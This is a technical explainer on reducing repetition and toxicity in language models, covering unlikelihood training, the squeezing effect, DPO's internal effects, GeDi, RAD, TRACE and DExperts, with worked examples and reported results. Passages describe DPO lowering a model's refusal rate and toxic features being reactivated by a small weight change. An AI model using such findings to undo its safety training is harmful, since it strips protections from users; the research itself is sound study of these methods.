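Some unwanted qualities have to be judged over a whole text rather than token by token; a toxicity classifier, for example, gives one score to the whole text. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) added reinforcement learning to unlikelihood training, to reward the model for a good score on the finished text. They tested this on repetition, with a reward of 1 minus the share of repeated 4-grams. On a small GPT-2 model with greedy search, unlikelihood training alone left 5.6% of 4-grams repeated, and adding the reward reduced this to between 0.5% and 0.9%, with almost the same perplexity. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the share was between 0.6% and 0.7% with or without the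 reward, so the reward made little difference. The paper left toxicity for future work.

*Antislop*'s training method, FTPO, compares tokens with each other, but *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) still applies the original type of unlikelihood penalty to selected tokens when training models to solve mathematics problems. Its appendix argues that the penalty's weight, α, must be small, and notes that the ordinary loss never pushes a logit by more than 1. With one negative candidate, the penalty always pushes each logit by less than α, so a large α lets the penalty dominate the ordinary loss.

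### Where the removed probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain why training against a text can further raise the probability of the text that was already most likely under the model. They studied gradient ascent, which directly lowers the log p of an unwanted text, and DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They did not study the unlikelihood loss.

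The four words from the first film example show the effect. Suppose the unwanted word is "fine", and a training step changes the logits directly. Gradient ascent pushes the logit of "fine" down by 0.95 and pushes each other logit up by that word's own probability. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are:

| Word | Before | Mask on "fine" | Gradient ascent on "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
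| awful | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| weak | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| fine | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

The mask raises the probability of every remaining word, whereas gradient ascent lowers the probability of "awful" and "weak" even though nobody penalised them, and "terrible" gains more than "fine" lost. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for simple models with a softmax output that the penalised label always falls in probability and the most likely of the other labels always rises. The remaining labels tend to fall when one label is much more likely than the rest, and the effect is worst when the penalised label was already unlikely.

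The unlikelihood penalty pushes the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, but is p_neg / (1 − p_neg) times as strong. For "fine", this factor is 1/19, and the same training step would lower "awful" only from 0.3000 to 0.2997. At a probability of 0.5 the two methods are equally strong, and at 0.9 the unlikelihood penalty is nine times as strong. It therefore acts mainly on likely tokens and is weak on unlikely ones, where squeezing does the most damage. Sequence-level training fits this pattern because it penalises tokens from greedy search, which were the model's most probable tokens.

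DPO often penalises unlikely text, especially in its off-policy form, where people or other models wrote the training examples. As training continues, the preferred and the rejected text can both become less likely. Ren and Sutherland found that none of the responses they tracked became more likely during this training. They explain that the probability moves to the outputs that were already most likely, which may lead the model to repeat phrases. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also reports that negative gradients in DPO make repetition worse. Penalising unwanted text can therefore cause the repetition that unlikelihood training was meant to prevent.

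*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy to reject. DPO pushes these answers down less as the preferred answer pulls ahead, but often the reduction is too small. On this account, squeezing comes from the excessive push rather than from preference training itself. This agrees with the arithmetic above, because the unlikelihood penalty fades as the unwanted token becomes rare.

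Yang and colleagues repeat an earlier concern that unlikelihood training can also make the correct token less likely if α is too large. The formula allows this, but with one negative candidate it happens only in extreme cases. For example, if the correct token has probability 0.1, the negative candidate 0.2 and a third token 0.7, α has to exceed about 22 before a small step on the logits lowers the correct token's probability. With many negative candidates, the penalties add up, so a smaller α can be enough.

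#### When the opposite answer gains

The probability can also go to a response with the opposite meaning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied DPO and other losses that compare a preferred response with a rejected one. They call it likelihood displacement when training widens the gap between the two but the preferred response becomes less likely.

In the simplest experiment, a model trained on one prompt at a time had to say, in a single token, whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to "yes" and other spellings of the same word.

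This happens because the last layer computes each token's logit as the product of that token's vector and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's. Suppose the vectors were single numbers, −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then increases the hidden state, because −1 − (−2) = 1. If the hidden state increases by 1, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" is now further ahead of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the model is also more likely to say "Yes".

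The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The cause was training pairs whose two responses had very similar hidden states. Removing those pairs prevented the problem and worked better than adding an ordinary likelihood term.

Token-level unlikelihood training already includes such a term at every position. When there is one negative candidate, this always pushes the correct token's logit up. The small rise in perplexity in Welleck and colleagues' experiment suggests that the correct tokens kept most of their probability. Sequence-level updates have no correct token to protect, and perplexity on human text wouldn't reveal a bad replacement in the model's own text.

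### What a training penalty does to hidden states

Unlike a mask, the unlikelihood penalty also changes the model's internal representations. Training passes the gradient back from the logits to the hidden state, and then through every layer being trained. In the film sentence, training adjusts the weights of these layers so that the last hidden state moves away from the vector for "terrible" and towards the vectors for the other words.

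These changes also affect other texts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When it learns from an image of a 4, it also becomes more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look similar. In the same way, penalising a word in one sentence can make that word less likely in similar sentences where it would be appropriate.

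A model's hidden states can change without the model losing the unwanted knowledge. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for toxic features in GPT-2 before and after DPO. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden states, then searched the weights for vectors that point in the same direction as the classifier's vector. Each of these vectors raises the logits of related words, such as insults, when the hidden state activates it.

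Each training pair contained a normal continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, generated by the original model, and a toxic one, generated by steering that model with PPLM. Training on these pairs reduced the average toxicity score on especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the model's most likely next word changed from a swearword to "work", though the swearword was still the third most likely.

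The toxic vectors, like the rest of the model, had hardly changed. Many tiny changes in the earlier layers added up to a small shift in the hidden state that activated the toxic vectors less. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training had made the model bypass these vectors without removing them. To check this, they reactivated the vectors with a small change to the weights, and the toxicity returned to its original level.

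*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found this explanation incomplete. It tested several models from before DPO, changing only the activity of their toxic vectors to match the level after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction came from changes elsewhere. This is consistent with the finding that the toxic vectors were still there after DPO.

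Unlikelihood training may affect a model's internals differently from DPO. DPO includes a restraint that keeps the model close to its original version, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why its changes were so small and widely spread. The unlikelihood loss has no such restraint, so it could change the weights more, but larger changes could also damage useful features.

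## GeDi: a small classifier model guides GPT-2

Unlikelihood training changes the model's weights, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Another approach leaves the weights alone and uses a small classifier to adjust the model's next-token distribution at every step. A classifier can take context into account, so it can penalise "trash" in an insult but not in a sentence about recycling. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to do this with little compute, using a version of GPT-2 Medium (about 355 million parameters) to guide GPT2-XL (1.5 billion).

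### Why an ordinary classifier is too slow

An ordinary classifier takes a text and returns one probability, such as the chance that the text is toxic. To compare possible next tokens, a program would have to add each one to the text and run the classifier on the result. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so generating 20 tokens would take about a million runs.

PPLM, the main earlier method, avoids this by changing the base model's hidden states. At each step, it works as follows:

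1. The base model reads the text so far and stores its hidden states.
2. A small classifier scores these states for the wanted quality.
3. The program calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the states to raise the score, and moves them slightly in that direction.
4. The base model computes the next token from the changed states.

The program usually repeats the second and third steps several times per token. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, estimate that a single update makes generation take four times as much computation, because the gradient has to pass back through the whole base model. Liu and colleagues used ten updates per token and measured 25.39 seconds for a 20-token continuation, compared with 0.094 seconds for plain GPT-2 Large. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation hardly changed: it was 51.8% with PPLM and 52.0% without.

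### From two forward passes to 50,000 class probabilities

GeDi's classifier is a class-conditional language model. Each training text starts with its label, such as "positive" or "negative", so the model learns the probability of each token given the label and the preceding tokens. People normally use such models to write text that fits a chosen label, but Krause and colleagues use theirs, the guide, to classify text.

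Bayes' rule turns the guide's token probabilities into a probability for the label c:

P(c | x_1 … x_t) = P(c) · L_c / Σ_c′ P(c′) · L_c′

Here L_c is the probability of the whole text under label c, which is the product of the guide's token probabilities, P(x_1 | c) · P(x_2 | x_1, c) · … · P(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, c). P(c) is the probability of label c before the text is considered, and the sum runs over both labels.

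All the factors except the last are the same for every candidate next token, so the program can store their product. One forward pass of a language model gives the last factor for the entire vocabulary. The program therefore needs only two forward passes, one under each label, to calculate a class probability for all 50,000 candidates.

Suppose the wanted label is "positive", the two labels are equally likely in advance, and the words "The film was" are equally probable under both. The guide gives "terrible" a probability of 0.02 under the positive label and 0.08 under the negative one, so the wanted-class probability of "terrible" is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. If "fine" has probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 respectively, its wanted-class probability is 0.9.

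#### Correcting for length

The formula becomes overconfident on long texts because it multiplies many small differences. Suppose every token in a text is 1.2 times as likely under the wanted label as under the unwanted one. After 50 tokens, the odds are 1.2^50, or about 9,100 to 1, and the probability of the wanted label is 0.9999. If the 50th token is instead an insult that is ten times as likely under the unwanted label, this probability falls only to 0.9987, so new words barely change the classifier's output by this point.

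Krause and colleagues therefore raise each text probability to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens and α is a scale that the guide learns during training:

P(c | x_1 … x_t) = P(c) · L_c^(α/t) / Σ_c′ P(c′) · L_c′^(α/t)

This replaces the total evidence with the average evidence per token. With α = 1, the probability of the wanted class in the example is 0.545 after the harmless token and 0.533 after the insult. The gap is ten times as large as before, but still small.

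#### The exponent ω

The program then multiplies the base model's probability by the wanted-class probability, raised to a power ω that sets the control strength:

P_new(x_t) ∝ P_LM(x_t) · P(c | x_1 … x_t)^ω

Suppose the base model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.6 and "fine" 0.4, and their wanted-class probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9, as above. With ω = 2, the products are 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024 and 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.324. Rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.07 and 0.93. With ω = 1, the rescaled values would be 0.25 and 0.75.

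Krause and colleagues used ω = 30, which is equivalent to adding 30 times the logarithm of the wanted-class probability to each logit. A token with a class probability of 0.9 loses about 3 points, and a token at 0.5 loses about 21. In the film example, this effectively bans "terrible" by multiplying the odds of "fine" over "terrible" by 4.5^30, or about 4 × 10^19.

The large exponent makes more sense after the length correction, which brings the class probabilities closer together. In the 50-token example, ω = 30 gives the insult half the weight of the harmless token. If the same insult were the first word of a text, its class probability would be 0.09 instead of 0.545, and the exponent would eliminate it. With a fixed α, the control is therefore much stronger at the beginning of a text than later. The penalty is also relative, so if all the likely candidates have equally low class probabilities,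 it cancels out when the program rescales, and the base model's probabilities determine the choice.

#### Removing low-scoring tokens

Krause and colleagues also filter the vocabulary, so that the selection rule can't pick a token with a poor class probability:

1. The program ranks the tokens by wanted-class probability.
2. It keeps tokens from the top of the list until their new probabilities add up to at least ρ, which is 0.2.
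3. It also keeps every other token whose wanted-class probability is above τ, which is 0.8.
4. It masks the rest.

In the film example with ω = 2, "fine" ranks first and already has a new probability of 0.93, so the program masks "terrible". A third word with a class probability of 0.85 would also stay. The second step guarantees that some tokens remain even when no class probability reaches 0.8. Guided texts also tended to end too early, which Krause and colleagues corrected with a bias term.

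### Why the guide doesn't turn everything into a movie review

The sentiment guide was trained on movie reviews. If the program simply favoured words likely to appear in positive reviews, it would raise the probability of "film" and "actor" in any text. Liu and colleagues saw this happen with a model trained on positive movie reviews, which tended to steer every text towards movies when it generated text by itself.

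Comparing two labels largely removes this problem, because only the differences between positive and negative reviews affect the result. If "film" has a probability of 0.03 under both labels, its class probability is 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5. "Carburettor" is much rarer in movie reviews, but if its probability is 0.00001 under both labels, its class probability is also 0.5. Both words then get the same weight, and the choice between them depends on the base model's probabilities.

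The cancellation is less reliable for words that are rare in the training data. If chance differences give "carburettor" a probability of 0.00002 under one label and 0.00001 under the other, its class probability is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Early in a text, ω = 30 would then make its weight more than 5,000 times what it would be at 0.5.

GeDi's guide works outside its training domain, but not equally well on all text. Liu and colleagues tested it on sentence openings from ordinary web pages. On neutral openings, it raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 86%. On openings that plain GPT-2 had always continued negatively, it raised that share to only 27%. When the goal was to continue positive openings negatively, human raters found GeDi's texts much less fluent and less relevant to the opening than those of DExperts, Liu and colleagues' own method.

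The labels can also be topics. Krause and colleagues trained a guide model on four topics and found that it could steer text towards new topics when given a keyword as the label. This works because the label is itself text, and the guide model learned in its earlier training which words go with it.

### Training the guide to classify

A model that predicts words well doesn't necessarily classify well. The ordinary training loss, L_gen, uses only the probability of each text under its correct label. Suppose the guide gives a toxic comment an average probability of 0.050 per token under "toxic" and 0.049 under "non-toxic". After the length correction (with α = 1), the comment's probability of being toxic is only 0.050 / 0.099, or about 0.505. Lowering the 0.049 would raise that probability but wouldn't improve L_gen.

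Krause and colleagues therefore add a second loss, L_disc, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability:

L = λ · L_gen + (1 − λ) · L_disc

If training reduces the comment's probability per token under "non-toxic" to 0.01, the correct label's probability rises to 0.83, and L_disc falls from 0.68 to 0.18. Like unlikelihood training, this second loss lowers the probability of text the model should not produce under a given label. But it changes only the guide's weights, not GPT2-XL's.

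Lowering λ puts more weight on classification, which makes the guide classify more accurately but raises its perplexity. It predicts text less well because separating the two labels can require less realistic word probabilities. This is a reasonable tradeoff, since GPT2-XL generates the text and the program uses the guide only to compare the labels. However, the guide must still give sensible probabilities to each next word for the comparison to be useful.

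### The detoxification experiment

For detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. To find openings that would lead GPT2-XL to produce toxic text without already containing an obvious insult, they took openings from toxic comments and dropped those that a separate classifier labelled toxic with high confidence. Human raters scored the toxicity and linguistic quality of 100 texts from each model.

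The raters found the guided texts significantly less toxic than those from GPT2-XL alone, and no worse in linguistic quality. Human ratings avoid the circularity of training against one toxicity classifier and grading with a similar one. However, 100 texts per model are enough to detect only a fairly large loss of quality. If ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1, a difference of up to about 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

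GeDi was also fast, taking 0.095 seconds per token. GPT2-XL alone took 0.060 seconds, so the guide added 58% to the time. PPLM took 3.116 seconds, about 33 times as long as GeDi. The proportion of extra computation depends on the size of the guide relative to the model it guides. Deng and Raffel estimate that GeDi needs 1.9 times the computation of plain GPT-2 Large, but only 1.01 times that of plain LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters.

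#### Whether the quality was unharmed

A later comparison casts doubt on the claim that GeDi doesn't harm the writing. Liu and colleagues used the released guide model, with the recommended settings, to steer GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. GeDi lowered the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.217 but raised perplexity from 25.45 to 60.03.

Both results can be true. A method that keeps GPT-2 from writing the most probable words will raise the text's perplexity under another GPT-2 model, even if readers don't mind. The recommended settings also include a repetition penalty, which probably accounts for part of the increase because human writing repeats many words. Still, perplexity more than doubled, and raters in the sentiment experiment noticed poor fluency, so steering at this strength is unlikely to preserve quality in general.

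### The tokeniser and the labels

GeDi multiplies the base model's and the guide's probabilities token by token, so both models must divide text into the same tokens. If the base model has a single token for "terrible" and the guide splits it into "terr" and "ible", the guide has no single probability to multiply by. A guide built from GPT-2 therefore works with other GPT-2 models but can't directly guide a model with a different tokeniser.

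A classifier that reads the whole candidate text can avoid this problem, but it may still work less well when the base model comes from a different family. Deng and Raffel used a classifier based on GPT-2 Small to steer both GPT-2 Large and LLaMA models. With the same settings, it reduced the toxicity probability from 0.257 to 0.005 for GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.215 to 0.081 for LLaMA 65B. They suspect that the difference in tokenisers is responsible, because splitting text in unusual ways can distort the classifier's scores. They recommend building the classifier from a small model in the same family as the base model.

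The guide also learns the mistakes in its training labels. If annotators too often mark harmless comments about a minority as toxic, the guide learns to associate the group's name with toxicity. If this lowers the name's probability of being classed as non-toxic from 0.50 to 0.45, then with ω = 30 the name keeps only 0.9^30, or about 4%, of the weight it would otherwise have. An error this small would hardly matter in a classifier that only sorts comments, but in GeDi it can nearly remove a word from the output. The same mechanism can suppress harmless text in some dialects.

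### Judging an unfinished sentence

An operator wants the finished text to be acceptable, but the guide can use only the words so far when the program chooses the next one. "You are such a" contains nothing offensive, although many of its likely continuations are insults. A quotation may begin with a slur and then condemn it.

Because the guide's training labels apply to whole comments, it can predict to some extent whether an unfinished text will turn out to be toxic. For example, it can learn that "You are such a" is more common in toxic comments. But these predictions are based on how the training comments continued, not on how GPT-2 would continue the text. The length correction also changes the class probabilities, so they are no longer direct estimates of how the text will turn out.

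Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, define the quantity that the program actually needs. For each candidate token, it is the probability that the finished text has the wanted quality, averaged over all possible continuations:

P(wanted | x_1 … x_t) = Σ P_LM(future | x_1 … x_t) · P(wanted | x_1 … x_t, future)

This is the correction that step-by-step masking lacks, with a classifier's probability in place of a strict rule. Suppose two candidates are equally harmless in themselves and have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If 60% of the continuations after the first are acceptable and 95% after the second, the products are 0.36 and 0.38, so the second becomes slightly more likely. Judging only the words so far would have left the first well ahead.

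#### Training on every prefix

As with masking, later methods can only estimate the average over all continuations. Deng and Raffel train a classifier to predict the finished text's score from every prefix, meaning every opening part of the text. The classifier's prediction after t tokens is r_t, the true score is r, and the text has l tokens:

loss = Σ t · (r_t − r)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

Suppose a text of three tokens has a true score of 0, and the classifier predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.01) / 6 = 0.1. It gives later predictions more weight because the classifier has seen more of the text by then.

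During generation, Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) runs the classifier on only the 20 or 50 most probable tokens. It multiplies each predicted score by a control strength β and adds the result to the token's logit. Unlike GeDi, it cannot classify the whole vocabulary in two passes. With 20 candidates, guiding GPT-2 Large takes about 3.4 times the computation of running it alone, but guiding LLaMA 65B takes only 1.03 times.

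#### Calculating the future with a simpler model

Weng and colleagues replace GPT-2's possible continuations with those of a hidden Markov model, which they train on text written by GPT-2. The model moves between a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. These states are separate from GPT-2's own hidden states, which the method doesn't change.

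The classifier gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weights of the tokens in a text to get the probability that the text is acceptable. This form lets the program average exactly over all the Markov model's possible continuations, working backwards from the end of the text.

Suppose the model has two states, calm and hostile, and that harmless words have a weight of 1 and insults a weight of 0.1. The calm state produces an insult 5% of the time, so its average weight is 0.955. The hostile state produces an insult 50% of the time, so its average weight is 0.55. The model stays calm with a probability of 0.9 and moves from hostile to calm with a probability of 0.2. If one token remains, the expected weight is 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91 after a calm state and 0.2 × 0.955 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63 after a hostile one. A harmless word that usually leads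 to the hostile state therefore loses probability before any insult appears.

The program calculates these values once and reuses them for every text, so generation takes only about 10% longer. The toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large fell from 0.254 to 0.026, while perplexity rose only from 25.57 to 27.51. A language model acting as judge also rated the texts from Google's Gemma 2B as less toxic and almost as fluent.

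A Markov model makes poor use of context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about someone fired "after just one". The standard Markov model predicts almost the same next word whether the person is a coach or an employee, although "season" fits only the coach. The paper's method, LTLA, uses the base model's hidden state to estimate which state the Markov model should be in, then calculates probabilities for the future text as before. It reduced the toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015, with a perplexity of 29.81 and 14% more decoding time.

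#### Comparing the results with GeDi's

Perspective API changes over time, so toxicity figures from different years aren't directly comparable. When Deng and Raffel rescored the earlier texts in 2023, plain GPT-2's toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.257, and GeDi's fell from 0.217 to 0.055. Weng and colleagues list the old GeDi figure beside a newer one for GPT-2, which makes GeDi seem to have almost no effect. The table below gives the plain model's figure from the same round of scoring.

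| Method | Plain GPT-2 Large | With the method | Cost relative to plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, original scoring | 0.520 | 0.217 | 2.9× (time) |
| GeDi, rescored in 2023 | 0.257 | 0.055 | 1.9× (estimated computation) |
| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 100 | 0.257 | 0.005 | 3.4× (estimated computation) |
| TRACE | 0.254 | 0.026 | 1.1× (time) |
| LTLA | 0.254 | 0.015 | 1.14× (time) |

With the rescored figure, GeDi's toxicity probability is about twice TRACE's, instead of eight times. The ranking also depends on control strength. RAD's toxicity probability falls from 0.076 at a strength of β = 10 to 0.001 at β = 300, but its text is more surprising and less varied at the highest setting.

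The two Markov methods have another advantage in this test because their classifier was trained on scores from Perspective API, which also graded the results, whereas GeDi's guide was trained on human labels. Some of their lead may therefore come from training on the grader's own scores rather than from looking ahead. The gain from better context was also tiny. LTLA predicted GPT-2's next words much more accurately than a standard Markov model, but it reached 0.015, compared with 0.016 for the standard model with a stronger control setting at nearly the same perplexity.

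## DExperts: adding and subtracting the scores of small models

GeDi turns the outputs of a small model into a class probability for each token. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead uses the logits (raw scores) of two small models directly: an expert trained on wanted text and an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. At each step, it adds the expert's logits to the base model's and subtracts the anti-expert's. Researchers first used this rule to make GPT-2 less toxic. Later versions make an untuned model behave like a chat model, or make a chat model refuse harmful requests more reliably.

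### The rule

All three models read the same text and compute a logit for every token. If z is the base model's logit for a token, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's, the new logit is:

z_new = z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

The control strength α determines how much the small models count. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is:

P_new ∝ P · (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

The two forms are equivalent because a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a number that is the same for every token, and that number cancels out when the program renormalises.

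For example, suppose only "fine", "terrible" and "long" can follow "The film was". The expert gives "fine" twice the probability that the anti-expert gives it, "terrible" half, and "long" the same. With α = 2, the program squares these ratios:

| Word | Base probability | Ratio P⁺/P⁻ | Ratio squared | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| terrible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
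| long | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

"Long" loses almost half its probability because "fine" gains so much, even though both small models give "long" the same score. With α = 1, the new probabilities would be 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

The ratio can also pick up signals that no blocklist could capture. Liu and colleagues give the example of the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic text gives "her" more weight than "his" as the next word. Neither word is offensive, but "her" is more likely to lead to a description of violence.

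### Why the program truncates the base distribution first

Sampling methods usually remove unlikely tokens just before drawing one. DExperts removes them earlier, filtering the base model's distribution with top-k or nucleus sampling before adding the small models' scores. It then samples from all the remaining tokens without filtering again.

This order matters because the ratio can be very large for rare tokens. A nonsense token might have a probability of 0.00001 under the base model, 0.0001 under the expert and 0.000001 under the anti-expert. Its ratio is 100, so with α = 2 the program multiplies its base probability by 10,000. The product is 0.1, as large as the one for "terrible" in the table. Such a ratio may be due to chance, since the small models have seen few examples of rare tokens. Truncating first removes these tokens before the ratio can raise their probability.

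The small models can only rescore words that the base model already scores highly. If all of those words lead to an insult, the expert can't add a better one.

### The detoxification test

Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. Both were GPT-2 models, in three sizes, and the base model was GPT-2 Large. The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, with α = 2 and 25 continuations per prompt.

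| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity (Dist-3) | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-2 Large, further trained on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 | 0.248 |
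| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

With large experts, toxicity probability fell by three quarters, while perplexity rose by 27%. GeDi did worse on both measures. The non-toxic expert was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2 when it generated text alone, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the two small models.

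Small experts reduced toxicity as well as large ones did, but the text was less fluent. They took twice as long as plain GPT-2 Large, while large experts took about three and a half times as long. Like GeDi's guide, both small models learn the annotators' mistakes.

### Why the anti-expert needs a matched expert

An operator may have examples of unwanted text but no suitable examples of wanted text. The base model can then take the expert's place, which changes the rule to:

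z_new = (1 + α) · z − α · z⁻

This version still reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, but perplexity doubled and diversity fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the worse perplexity and diversity to a less effective contrast. The anti-expert was trained on online comments, so it differs from the base model in style and subject matter as well as in toxicity.

The word "article" might have a probability of 0.02 under both comment models and 0.005 under the base model. With a matched expert, the ratio is 1 and the word keeps its weight. Without one, the ratio is 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25. Raising this to the power α = 2 gives about 0.06, so the word loses about 94% of its weight merely because people use it often in comments.

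The modified rule also exaggerates differences between the base model's own probabilities. With α = 2, it cubes the base probabilities before dividing by the square of the anti-expert's. If the anti-expert gives two words equal probability and the base model gives one twice the probability of the other, the new odds are 8 to 1. This probably explains part of the loss of diversity.

The sentiment experiment that included GeDi shows another weakness of using only an anti-expert, which is that moving away from negative text gave little guidance about how to write positive text. Liu and colleagues tried to steer GPT-2 towards positive text using an expert trained on about 5,000 positive movie reviews and an anti-expert trained on about 4,700 negative ones. On neutral openings, the two models together produced positive continuations 94% of the time, compared with 61% for the anti-expert alone.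 On openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the figures were 36% and 4%.

Even with both models, steering can change what a text says. In a preliminary experiment on rewriting sentences, the input "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant". A sentiment classifier would score this as a success, although the complaint has disappeared.

### Human raters, GPT-3 and a small training set

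Liu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare 240 pairs of continuations from DExperts and plain GPT-2. The raters chose the DExperts text as less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2's, and found the two equally fluent. The fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 looks much larger, but that measure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters saw randomly chosen ones, most of which were probably harmless under either method. Their fluency ratings suggest that readers barely notice a 27% rise in perplexity, at least in such short texts.

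DExperts doesn't need the base model's weights. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 Ada, a small version of GPT-3, returned the log probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues adjusted these with their GPT-2 experts and sampled from the result. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about as low as when GPT-2 was the base model.

DExperts reduced average maximum toxicity to roughly GeDi's level even when its small models were trained on only 40,960 tokens of each kind, or about 650 comments. Training took about three minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). An operator with an unusual definition of unwanted text could therefore collect the examples by hand, although larger training sets worked better.

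All these continuations had at most 20 tokens, too few to show whether the method keeps longer text coherent or free of toxicity. This limit is still common. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, use it to test an alternative that requires no auxiliary models, such as an expert or anti-expert. Their program makes small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and scores the resulting continuations for toxicity. It uses the scores to estimate which direction lowers toxicity, then moves the vectors that way. The program therefore has to generate several continuations to produce one final continuation.

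### Proxy tuning: borrowing the effect of chat training

Three years after DExperts, the same rule served a broader purpose. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used it to give a large model the effects of further training without changing its weights. The expert is a small chat model, the anti-expert is the same small model before its chat training, and α is 1:

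z_new = z_large + (z_small,chat − z_small,untuned)

The difference in brackets represents what chat training changed in the small model. Liu and colleagues took it from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and added it to the untuned 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, or 2,048 for open-ended instructions, so these tests cover much longer texts than the detoxification experiment. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

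| Test | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat model | 7B chat model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wins on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% |
| True and informative answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% |

In the toxicity test, the prompt lists hateful sentences about a group and asks for more. Proxy tuning eliminated toxic continuations, but so did the small chat model by itself, so the test doesn't show a benefit from combining the models. The other three tests do, because the proxy-tuned model beat the small chat model on each. It also gave true and informative answers more often than the large chat model. Averaged over five scores, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the large model,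 but on mathematics it closed only about half.

Steering a larger base model with a small expert doesn't always work better than using the expert alone. When the expert was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Python code, it solved 68.9% of a set of programming problems by itself, while the proxy-tuned 13-billion-parameter model solved 65.7%.

#### Which tokens change

In these tests, proxy tuning replaced the untuned model's top-ranked token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, most often at the beginning of an answer. Adjusting only the first few tokens, which would save time, worked poorly because the untuned model soon fell into endless repetition.

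In mathematics answers, proxy tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model has to set up the right calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one result is correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that proxy tuning contributes more to the steps of the reasoning than to facts.

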